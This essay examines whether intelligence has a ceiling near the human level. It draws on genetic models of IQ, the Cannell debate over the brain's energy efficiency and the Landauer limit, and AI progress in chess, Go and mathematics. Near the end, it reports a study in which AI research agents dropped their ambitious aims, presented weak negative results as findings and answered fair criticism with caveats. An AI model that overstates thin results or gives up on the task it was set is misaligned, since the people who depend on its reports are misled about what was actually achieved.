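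Results for intelligence tests are more disputed. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) combined data from 178,076 siblings, and the geneticist Sasha Gusev used its results to argue that intelligence is less directly genetic than height. Alexander later described a preprint that found an error in how the study had filled in siblings' missing DNA data. According to his summary on a wiki page titled *Sasha Gusev*, intelligence and height looked similar after the error was corrected. Many sibling comparisons are also weakened by assuming that siblings don't affect each other, as Valstad, Eilertsen and colleagues point out in *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* (2026).

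If the effects of genetic variants were about a fifth smaller, a child's intelligence would be harder to predict from DNA, but the ceiling in Hsu's calculation would hardly change. If common variants explain 19 per cent of the differences in test scores through 10,000 sites where both versions are equally common, the best combination would be 141 × √0.19, or about 62 standard deviations (SD) above average. Reducing every effect to 82 per cent of its size lowers this to about 51 SD. The ceiling would be close to the intelligence of living people only if the effects stopped being additive.

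### Why the effects may stop adding up

These calculations quickly go beyond the evidence, as a debate about designing babies shows. *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman, estimated that choosing the best of 500 embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 12 points, and that making 500 edits to one embryo would raise it by about 50. Embryo selection is limited to genetic combinations that the parents might produce by chance, while editing could go well beyond them.

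The data scientist Jan Christian Refsgaard objected that nobody knows what IQ measures far outside the range from 70 to 130, where about 95 per cent of people score. He also guessed that two-thirds of the measured effects are not causal. If two-thirds of the sites in the last calculation had no causal effect, the best combination would still be about 20 SD above average. His objection to extrapolating IQ that far is therefore the more serious one.

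Genetic effects that look additive among living people could stop adding up at more extreme values. Suppose a person's variants add up to x standard deviations (SD) above average, but the resulting intelligence is x − x²/40. At x = 2, intelligence would be 1.9 SD above average, so the effects would look almost perfectly additive among most living people. Intelligence would peak at 10 SD above average when x = 20, and more of the same variants would then lower it. At x = 40, the person would be no more intelligent than average. Something like this might happen if, for example, variants that make neurons slightly easier to excite helped in small numbers but caused seizures when thousands were combined.

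Hsu has a good explanation for why genetic effects look additive today: if two variants interact but each is rare, few people have both, so the interaction hardly affects the differences between people. We can't infer from this what would happen if someone had thousands of helpful variants at once. Height provides a little evidence from beyond the usual range. In 2018, Corinne Sexton and colleagues found that the basketball player Shawn Bradley, who is 2.29 metres tall and has no known growth disorder, has an exceptionally high genetic score for height. He is only one person, and was noticed because he is tall, but the effects of common variants can evidently still add up in someone whose height is about 7 SD above average.

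Side effects might become a problem before intelligence stops rising. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), compared Hsu's plan to designing a car in which every part serves only speed, so that it might have terrible brakes and seats. Alexander replied that, on average, people with higher IQs are taller and healthier, commit fewer crimes and live longer. In one study he cites, people with an IQ of 115 were 20 per cent more likely than people of average IQ to survive to 76.

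These links count against the idea that most differences in intelligence come from trade-offs with health. They fit mutation load well, since a mutation that damages cells throughout the body could harm both the brain and the heart. But Gwern overstates the pattern in *Embryo selection* when he says that variants for intelligence are "uniformly" linked to less disease. Savage and colleagues found that these variants are also linked to a higher chance of autism. Alexander himself points out that a person who can do without one variant that protects the heart may not be able to do without ten.

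Chickens are an example of such harm. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, breeders have made them about 40 SD heavier than their wild ancestors, but modern chickens are not especially healthy. It argues that breeders care about health only when it affects profits, whereas parents would care much more. But it advises against going much beyond the natural human range at first, because breeders could check their animals over many generations and nobody has done this with edited people.

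IQ has no natural unit, which also becomes a serious problem at 100 SD. Breeders can count eggs and weigh the oil in maize, so they can see whether a large change in SDs is a large change in the trait they want. Nobody knows whether a person with an IQ of 1,500 would be any better at science than a person with an IQ of 1,000.

### What would decide between the explanations

The most useful study would sequence the complete DNA of many families and give everyone a long, reliable intelligence test. If rare harmful variants explained most of the differences between siblings, and the average person had only a few dozen that mattered, the most intelligent people would probably be close to the best the present human design allows. If common variants explained most of the differences, many possible combinations of them would probably produce higher intelligence than any living person has.

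Researchers could also study which genetic variants exceptional people have inherited. These people should have unusually few damaging variants if mutation load explains their intelligence, or unusually many helpful common ones if the common-variant explanation is right. If those common variants had drawbacks, such as higher energy needs or weaker resistance to infection, trade-offs would explain why selection had not spread them. If researchers found no drawbacks, the variants may affect the number of children too little for selection to have spread them yet. That would fit the ancient DNA evidence that selection was still changing the genetic score for intelligence after farming began.

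Researchers could test whether effects keep adding up by checking whether an extra helpful variant raises test scores as much among people with very high genetic scores as among everyone else. If the benefit shrank, the ceiling might be near. But even among a million people, the highest genetic score would be only about 5 SD above average, so researchers can't learn from surveys of living people what would happen at 33 SD, let alone 100.

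Breeding experiments with animals could go further. In the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding one line of rats from those that learned a maze well and another from those that learned it poorly. After seven generations, the two lines' scores hardly overlapped, and further selection did little to widen the gap. In 1949, Lloyd Searle found that the rats bred to do well in Tryon's maze were not generally better at other learning tasks. A modern experiment would need to select for performance on many different tasks and use far more animals.

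## Whether a limit on brains is a limit on machines

Even the best brain that evolution or genetic engineering could produce would have to fit in a skull and run on food. A computer doesn't have to do either, but it needs power, gives off heat and sends signals along wires, so some of the limits on brains may apply to it too.

### Which constraints a computer escapes

AISafety.info lists five advantages that machines could have over brains: size, speed, copying, editing and working without rest.

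A computer can be as big as a warehouse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence*, call adding servers a straightforward way to give AI more computing power, and brains have no equivalent. According to AISafety.info, most estimates suggest that a brain does far less computation than a modern data centre. That seems right, and a brain also holds less memory. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, store about a quadrillion bits (a million billion zeros and ones). Nvidia's B200, a chip made for AI, has about 1.5 trillion bits of fast memory, so about 650 of them could hold as much as a brain. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could hold as much as about 150 brains.

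AISafety.info also says that signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. Cannell puts the fastest nerve fibres at about 100 metres per second and signals in wires at about half the speed of light, which is 1.5 million times faster. The ratio is far higher for thin fibres without myelin, which are much slower.

However, a machine can't have the full advantage in both size and speed at once. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, a signal in a wire could travel 225 kilometres. But if the machine thinks a thousand times faster than a brain, its signals have only a thousandth of the time, enough to travel 225 metres.

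| Speed of thought compared with a brain | Widest machine with no more delay, relative to its speed, than a brain |
|---|---|
| The same | 225 kilometres |
| 1,000 times faster | 225 metres |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 22 centimetres |

A warehouse-sized mind could run about a thousand times faster than ours while keeping its distant parts coordinated. At a million times our speed, it would have to be roughly brain-sized or let its parts work more independently. Real data centres fall somewhat short of these limits because switches and processors add delays.

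Copying is probably a bigger advantage. Raising and training a scientist takes 20 years or more, while a file of a quadrillion bits could be copied in less than three hours over a connection that carries 100 billion bits a second. Each copy needs computing power to run, but AISafety.info points out that the computing power used to train one model can run many copies of it. Identical copies would have the same blind spots, though, so a thousand of them would probably be less useful than a thousand equally able people with different ideas.

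It is less clear how much machines gain from being easy to edit. Engineers can change any number in an AI model, but they often don't know what a given number does, as AISafety.info acknowledges. In a LessWrong discussion, Cannell added that a trained network depends on the design it had during training, so nobody can freely redesign it afterwards. Still, engineers can try a change on a copy of the model and delete the copy if it gets worse, which surgeons can't do with a brain.

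A machine that runs all 8,760 hours of the year works 4.4 times as many hours as a person who works 2,000, and it doesn't have to retire. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about a quadrillion bits through the senses in a lifetime, about as many as the brain can store, and thinks the match is probably not a coincidence. If he is right, a person who lived for a thousand years might run out of storage, whereas a computer's owner could add more memory.

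Brains and computers share the constraints of power, heat, wiring and noise. Chips, like brains, consist mostly of wiring. Random thermal motion disturbs both transistors and ion channels, and a chip that gets too hot stops working. The argument that physics imposes much the same limit on machines as on brains therefore depends on energy.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always uses some energy. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. Two possible starting states have become one. The basic laws of physics don't let differences between states simply disappear, so the lost difference has to go into the surroundings, as heat. The smallest possible amount is

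E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, this is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy that one electron gains when it crosses a voltage of one volt.

This is so little energy that the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about ten billion trillion bits a second, by an estimate in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). By Cannell's figures, the brain has about 200 trillion synapses, each active about once every two seconds, for a total of about 100 trillion synaptic operations a second. The energy used for each operation could therefore erase about 100 million bits. By such comparisons, the brain looks extremely wasteful. Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that it was about a million times less efficient than the limit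 allows.

### Why Cannell thinks the brain is close to the limit

Cannell argues that this comparison leaves out most of what a working computer needs. A bit with an energy of 0.02 eV is useless, because heat flips it about half the time. At 0.1 eV, the error rate falls to about 1 in 100. Reliable computing takes about 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

He then adds the wiring, treating a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long. He assumes that moving a reliable bit from one tile to the next uses about 1 eV. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs at least 1 watt, or about 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

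Synapses need energy too. Cannell compares the work of a synapse to multiplying two numbers with a precision of up to 8 bits, or 256 levels. A synapse represents a number by how many charged particles cross it, and that count varies randomly by about its square root. To keep the variation down to one part in 256, a synapse needs about 256 × 256 = 65,536 particles. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication takes more than 6,000 eV. For the whole brain, Cannell estimates between 0.1 and 1 watt. He notes that the particle count is close to neuroscientists' estimates for real synapses.

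Wiring and synapses together need up to about 2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for its size. A smaller brain could save more energy because its wires would be shorter, but it would be harder to cool.

### Slowness as the price of low power

Computer chips switch about a million times faster than neurons can fire, but Cannell doesn't think this shows that neurons are badly designed. He calculates that electronic switches could run about a thousand times faster than neurons even at the brain's very low voltages. But each operation uses energy, so power use rises in proportion to speed. An artificial brain as efficient as ours would need about 10 watts at our speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times our speed and 10 megawatts at a million times.

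A designer limited to 10 watts has to choose between a small, fast memory and a huge, slow one. Cannell thinks the huge one is better for an animal that has to learn from a lifetime of experience.

He also argues that the brain wastes few steps. People can recognise a complicated scene in 0.1 to 1 second. Each step through the brain's circuits takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes only about 10 to 100 steps. If no program could do the job in many fewer steps, a machine could think faster than an artificial brain only by having faster hardware.

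This part of Cannell's case is much weaker than the part about energy. Vision is an ancient ability, and evolution tends to have refined those most. He says there is a strong case that brains are inefficient at newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. Science and engineering are also recent, and he offers no comparable calculation for them.

### Where the critics' numbers differ

In 2023, the LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil published a reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. DaemonicSigil accepts the Landauer limit but rejects nearly everything Cannell adds to it.

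| Operation | Cannell's estimate | Minimum according to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit reliably | about 1 eV | about 0.02 eV |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers | about 6,000 eV | less than 0.32 eV |
| Moving one bit along a millimetre of wire | 100,000 to 1,000,000 eV | none |

The disagreement about erasing a bit is over whether a computer has to throw away the energy that protected it. A bit can be stored as a particle in one of two hollows, with a high wall between them that stops heat from knocking the particle across and changing the bit. In Landauer's example, the computer erases the bit by raising one hollow until the particle spills over the wall, which uses nearly as much energy as lifting the particle over the wall. But the wall is no longer needed once the bit can be discarded, so the computer could lower the wall first and then gently push the particle to one side.

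DaemonicSigil simulated both methods in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. With an error rate of one in a quadrillion, Landauer's method used about 20 kT and the gentler one about 0.8 kT, where kT is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. Michael Frank, a researcher on low-energy computing whom both sides had cited, commented that such methods generally take longer. He added that most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

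Published physics supports parts of both positions. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2020) showed that if the controls follow a sequence that is the same forwards and backwards, reliable erasure dissipates far more energy than the Landauer limit, and the amount grows without bound as errors approach zero. The paper recommends sequences that differ in the two directions. The extra energy is therefore required for some ways of erasing a bit, but not for all of them.

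DaemonicSigil points out that a computer can multiply without imitating a synapse. It can store each number as eight separate bits, and erasing the 16 bits of two numbers takes at least 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. This minimum counts only the inputs. A real multiplier also produces and moves intermediate results, and all existing chips use far more than 0.32 eV per multiplication.

The wiring matters most because it is the largest item in Cannell's total. The Landauer limit applies to erasing a bit, and moving one doesn't erase it. For example, DaemonicSigil points out that a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had already accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals with almost no loss, but he thinks both are impractical for the short connections inside a chip.

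In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes argues that even ordinary metal wires are far from a physical limit. He explains that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use about (500 ÷ 0.7)², or half a million, times the energy they need. Engineers could avoid this by putting a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor or by inventing a switch that works at very low voltage. Byrnes thinks both are possible in principle but extremely hard to manufacture.

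Byrnes also explains why Cannell's figure agrees with measurements of real chips. The usual formula for the energy lost in a wire gives a similar figure at the voltages that chips happen to use, so the agreement, which had seemed to be good evidence for Cannell's figure, doesn't show that wires behave like rows of tiles. Byrnes says they don't, because the voltage rises along the whole of a short wire at almost the same time, and nothing has to copy the bit from one nanometre to the next.

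### The prize contest

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them, offered a prize for checking them in depth. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that he chose four winners, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil, who each received $150. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

Another winner, spxtr, calculated that a real 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre. That is roughly 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules that spxtr took to be Cannell's lower bound. This shows that no general law requires a wire to lose as much energy as Cannell's tiles. But a thick cable can't replace the wires in a chip, so the result doesn't show that anyone could build a better chip.

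Gietelink Oldenziel rewarded new technical arguments but did not rule on who was right, saying he was not qualified to judge. He had nevertheless become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

Cannell replied to his critics that he had meant only conventional computers, which, like brains and all present chips, throw away the energy of each bit they erase. He agreed that he should say so more carefully. With that qualification, his estimate is much easier to defend, but it becomes a claim about engineering that a new kind of switch could overturn.

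Physicists also disagree about how much better an unconventional computer could be. Frank thinks that reversible computers, which avoid most erasures by running their steps backwards, could in theory go below the Landauer limit for ordinary computing. Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks they would save nothing overall, because reusing the computer requires erasing everything it has stored. But he doesn't think the brain is near the limit either. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within about a factor of 100 of it, and he expects neurons to do much worse, though he says he doesn't know.

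### Efficiency is not capacity

Suppose that Cannell is right, and nobody ever builds a computer more efficient than a brain. An artificial brain that runs a thousand times faster than ours then needs 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few electric ovens. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at 946 megawatts. That would be enough for

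946,000 kilowatts ÷ 10 kilowatts = 94,600

of these fast brains, if the hardware existed and none of the power went on cooling. Each would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. Together they would do as much as 94.6 million people who never slept, about ten times the number of full-time researchers that UNESCO counted in the whole world in 2018.

Nobody can build such hardware yet. But the example assumes it is no more efficient than the brain, and the result is still far beyond what any person or university could do. A forager's diet could spare only 10 to 20 watts for the brain, while a machine can use as much power as its owner can pay for.

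More thinking is not necessarily better thinking, though. In the comments on DaemonicSigil's reply, a critic of Cannell compared one human scientist with a large group of chimpanzees working together at enormous speed. The critic argued that the human would do better science, and that a single brain three times the size of ours might similarly outperform many ordinary brains. Cannell answered that humans pulled ahead mainly because language let them learn from everyone who had lived before. He doesn't expect a bigger brain to bring another change on that scale, and thinks the greatest advantage of digital minds will probably be speed.

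The chimpanzee comparison can't settle this, because humans differ from chimpanzees in both brain size and language. But even if Cannell is right, a mathematician who could do a thousand years of work in a year would be far more capable than any living one. The need to run experiments would hold such a mind back much more in medicine than in mathematics.

### How present chips compare with the brain

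The gap in energy efficiency between brains and chips depends heavily on what we compare. For raw arithmetic, it is now fairly small. A B200 chip does about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Cannell's figures put the brain at 10 to 100 trillion per joule, or 2 to 20 times as many.

The gap is much larger when a chip has to fetch its numbers from separate memory, as most chips do. A synapse stores the number it multiplies by. Cannell calculates that reading a quadrillion bits from memory 3 centimetres away uses about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 30,000 times the power of a brain. AI companies reduce the problem by fetching each number once and using it to answer many people at the same time.

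Using a trained model takes little energy. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A human brain at 15 watts uses that much in about 58 seconds, so a person who needs more than a minute to write an equally good answer uses more energy, even counting only the brain.

Training an AI model can take far more energy than a human brain uses by adulthood. Meta reported in 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 Scout, a medium-sized model, for 5 million hours of chip time at up to 700 watts per chip, or about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours. A brain running at 15 watts uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, about 1/1,300 as much. But Meta had to train the model only once, so if more than about 1,300 copies are in use, the training energy per copy is less than a brain uses in those 20 years.

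Machines also need far more data than people do. Scout learned from about 40 trillion tokens of text and images. If they were all text, that would be about 30 trillion words, or 300,000 times the roughly 100 million words from which a child learns to talk. Cannell puts everything an older person has heard, read or thought at about 10 billion words, and Scout's total would still be 3,000 times larger.

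He suggests that counting only words is unfair to machines. At his rate of 10 bits per word, Scout's data comes to about 300 trillion bits, less than a third of what he thinks a person's senses take in over a lifetime. But people born blind take in far less of this information and still learn to speak and reason as well as anyone else. So most of the gap is probably real, and brains get more out of each example.

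Machines have narrowed this gap in some games. Cannell mentions EfficientZero, which learned to play Atari video games at a human level from two hours of play. It made up for its lack of experience by simulating a huge number of possible moves. As with AlphaGo Zero, this works much better in games than in most of the world.

### What efficiency does limit

Efficiency has a large effect on cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one of Cannell's fast brains would use $1 of electricity an hour and do a thousand hours of thinking in that time. A brain-sized network that used 300 kilowatts to run at ordinary speed would cost $30 an hour, about as much as a skilled worker in a rich country. Efficiency matters even more in a robot, which can't carry a data centre. Kim and Kim want engineers to copy the brain's methods partly for this reason.

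Power also limits how many such minds there could be. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and all of it could run about 350 million fast brains at 10 kilowatts each. Running more would require building more power stations or slowing the brains down.

Cannell was mainly interested in how quickly AI could improve. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the best possible computer, hardware that matched it could still improve a millionfold, and very capable AI might make those improvements quickly. If the brain is already near the limit for conventional computers, machines will have made most of the possible gains by the time they match it.

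Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates that CMOS, the technology in nearly all present chips, can reach at most about 290 trillion operations per joule at 16-bit precision, though the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower. A B200 chip performs about 2.25 trillion operations per joule, so chips could still become about 130 times more efficient. That is seven doublings, or 14 years of progress if efficiency doubles every two years.

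At 8-bit precision, the same estimate comes to about 1.2 quadrillion operations per joule, 12 to 120 times better than Cannell's figures for the brain. The comparison is rough, since a synapse also stores its number. But it suggests that even conventional chips may eventually do arithmetic more efficiently than neurons. After that, further gains would have to come from better programs or new hardware, such as the low-voltage switches Byrnes describes.

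## What happened when machines passed the human level

If a limit just above human intelligence applied to every kind of mind, machines would run into it too. Their progress would slow near the level of the best humans on many unrelated tasks. A slowdown on a single task would be much weaker evidence, because that task may have a low ceiling, as draughts does. Marion Tinsley, its greatest player, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect machine could have done little more than draw with Tinsley.

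### Chess and Go

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player whose rating is d points below an opponent's can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player 200 points behind scores 0.24, and one 400 points behind scores 0.09.

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Programs took about 49 years to cross that range, gaining about 42 points a year. By these figures, they reached the top of the range around 2009, though *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates this to 2005 or earlier.

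By 2020 the best chess programs had ratings of about 3,500. They had gained about 620 points since passing the best human, or 41 to 56 points a year, depending on when they passed. Progress did not slow at the human level. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 per cent of a decade's gains to faster computers and the rest to better programming.

Progress has slowed since then, and the best chess programs are now rated around 3,600. They draw most of their games against each other unless the organisers choose unbalanced starting positions, so they may be near the task ceiling. If so, that ceiling is about 700 points above the best human, who could expect about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games against a program at that level. The exact gap is uncertain because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing other programs.

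Go programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts (2020). DeepMind published ratings for successive versions of its program AlphaGo:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| Beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| Won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, January 2017 | 4,858 |
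| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo gained about 119 rating points a month before it beat Lee and about 112 a month over the next ten months. By these ratings, the version that beat him would win about one game in 4,100 against AlphaGo Zero.

A program that is much stronger than humans on average can still have weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by using a trick that another program had discovered. Humans, too, had room to improve, even after playing Go for thousands of years. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professionals and found that their decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared.

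In StarCraft, a computer war game, progress looks more like it stopped at the human level. Programs took about 20 years to reach a high professional standard. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. DeepMind then moved on to other work, so we don't know how much better AlphaStar could have become.

### Why the human range can look wide or narrow

Chess machines took half a century to cross the gap in skill between people whose brains are almost the same. This slow progress didn't fit Yudkowsky's earlier argument that the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so a machine might pass Einstein a day after reaching the average. Scott Alexander discussed the puzzle in 2017 in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex.

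Alexander suggests that most people use their brains very inefficiently for chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is very slow no matter how fast the computer is. A chess beginner may be in a similar position, while a master has found a way to use more of the brain's computing power.

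Alexander doubted that this was the full explanation, because driving relies on abilities that brains have always needed, and self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst and best human drivers. The cars have since improved. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, the self-driving car company Waymo reported that its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, though the comparison was with typical drivers, not the best.

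He also considered that a machine may be far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average stays within the human range for years. Or the human range may really be enormous. If a chimpanzee scored 20 on some scale and Einstein 200, an average person might score 100, and most of the work of building a machine as intelligent as Einstein would come after it matched the average person.

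For chess, one of Alexander's readers offered a simpler explanation. Programs crossed the human range slowly because their method was inefficient, whatever the differences between human brains. A rough calculation supports this. Early programs mostly searched through possible sequences of moves. A position offers about 35 moves, but a good search can skip so many of them that looking one half-move further takes only about six times as much work (the square root of 35). If computers double in speed every two years, they need about five years to become six times as fast. Experiments by Ken Thompson around 1980 suggested that each extra half-move added about 200 points, so programs should have gained about 39 points a year, close to the 42 they actually gained.

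Much of the range also reflects practice. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating was about 2,060 when he was ten and later reached a record 2,882, so he gained about 800 points with the same brain. Grace adds that similar brains need not mean a narrow range of ability, since a dead person's brain also looks much like a living one.

AI Impacts found that image recognition programs went from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one in three years. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, then improved by about a third as much again. The time a machine takes to cross the human range therefore depends on the task and the method, and a slow crossing is not evidence that a limit is near.

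### Tests that end at 100 per cent

Tests of mathematics have a maximum score, although mathematics itself does not. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge specialists. When the test began in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent in one run. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the test, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

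The problems come from many specialities, so probably no single mathematician could match that score. But someone had to know the answer to each problem before the test could be marked. A mind just able to solve all the problems and a mind a thousand times better would both score 100 per cent. A graph of the scores would flatten there, and because humans set the questions, machines would seem to have reached a limit at the level of the best humans.

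Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 of them, all posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One model, Astra, solved two problems, and the others solved none. With further attempts and bigger budgets, Astra solved five, including one that Erdős had raised in 1931.

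A score of two out of 68 is higher than the human score on these problems, which was zero. But the comparison is unfair to humans, because a list of unsolved problems leaves out everything people have managed to solve. A machine that was different from us but no better would probably solve a few, so we need to compare how quickly machines and people solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, less than three months after the list was drawn up, with many of the solutions coming in a single OpenAI release. If mathematicians without AI would have solved one in 50 of these problems each year, we would expect 0.34 solutions in three months, and 17 is 50 times as many.

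Thomas Bloom, who runs the website the problems came from, has good reason to be careful about such claims. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but the model had only found existing solutions that Bloom didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For the new test he chose problems he considered especially interesting and difficult, most of which had attracted a lot of attention.

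### How much of the new mathematics is right?

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims complete solutions to 63 per cent of these problems, and that its model had tried about 4,000. If the claims are right, the model completely solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

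Only about 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and had to repair 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

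The unchecked share may shrink quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. People still have to check that the Lean version states the right problem.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines long, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several Lean proof checkers without finding a fault. Hours after the announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If Masullo's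 proof is correct, a human could also prove the hypothesis without AI.

Machines may also be winning by doing more of the same kind of work that people do. OpenAI's model proved part of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and a committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished this part by the 1990s (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). He thinks the rest of the problem, which has no such earlier work to build on, is still far from solved. If machines solved that soon, it would be much better evidence of deeper thinking.

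A few of the new results concern the limits on how well any system could do a task. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any program can solve certain problems. In October, OpenAI released what it says is a disproof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If the disproof is correct, the apparent limit reflected only the methods people had thought of.

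In matrix multiplication, the arithmetic on large tables of numbers that AI relies on, humans may by contrast have been close to the limit. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows as a power of n. The obvious method has a power of 3, and human mathematicians had reduced it to about 2.371. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI has presented a proof that the lowest possible power is exactly 2.25. If the proof survives review, people had already achieved 0.629 of a possible reduction of 0.75, or 84 per cent.

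### Two research projects that failed

Research usually involves choosing a good question and deciding what would answer it, and no computer can check those choices. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested an AI agent on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two unpublished AI papers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

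The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

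Two papers are a very small sample, the authors knew that an AI had written the work, and newer models have appeared since. Still, biased marking is unlikely to explain scores this low. They show that machines that beat us at some intellectual tasks can be far worse than good researchers at others. This is evidence against the view that machines have already overtaken us in general, but it isn't evidence of a ceiling at our level, because these agents hadn't reached it.

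AI reviewers had raised many of the same faults while the agents were working, and never recommended accepting a paper. Although this criticism was fair, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and couldn't use it to make a better plan.

### Does learning from human text stop at the human level?

A more specific reason to expect machines to stall near the human level is that a language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, so perhaps it can learn to think only as well as the writers do.

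Suppose that in some chess position 70 per cent of experts play a natural but inferior move and 30 per cent find the best one. A model trained to predict the experts' moves is penalised by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the move the expert played. If its predictions match those percentages, its average penalty is 0.61. If it instead puts 90 per cent on the best move and 10 per cent on the inferior one, its average penalty rises to 1.64, so training pushes it back towards the experts' mistake.

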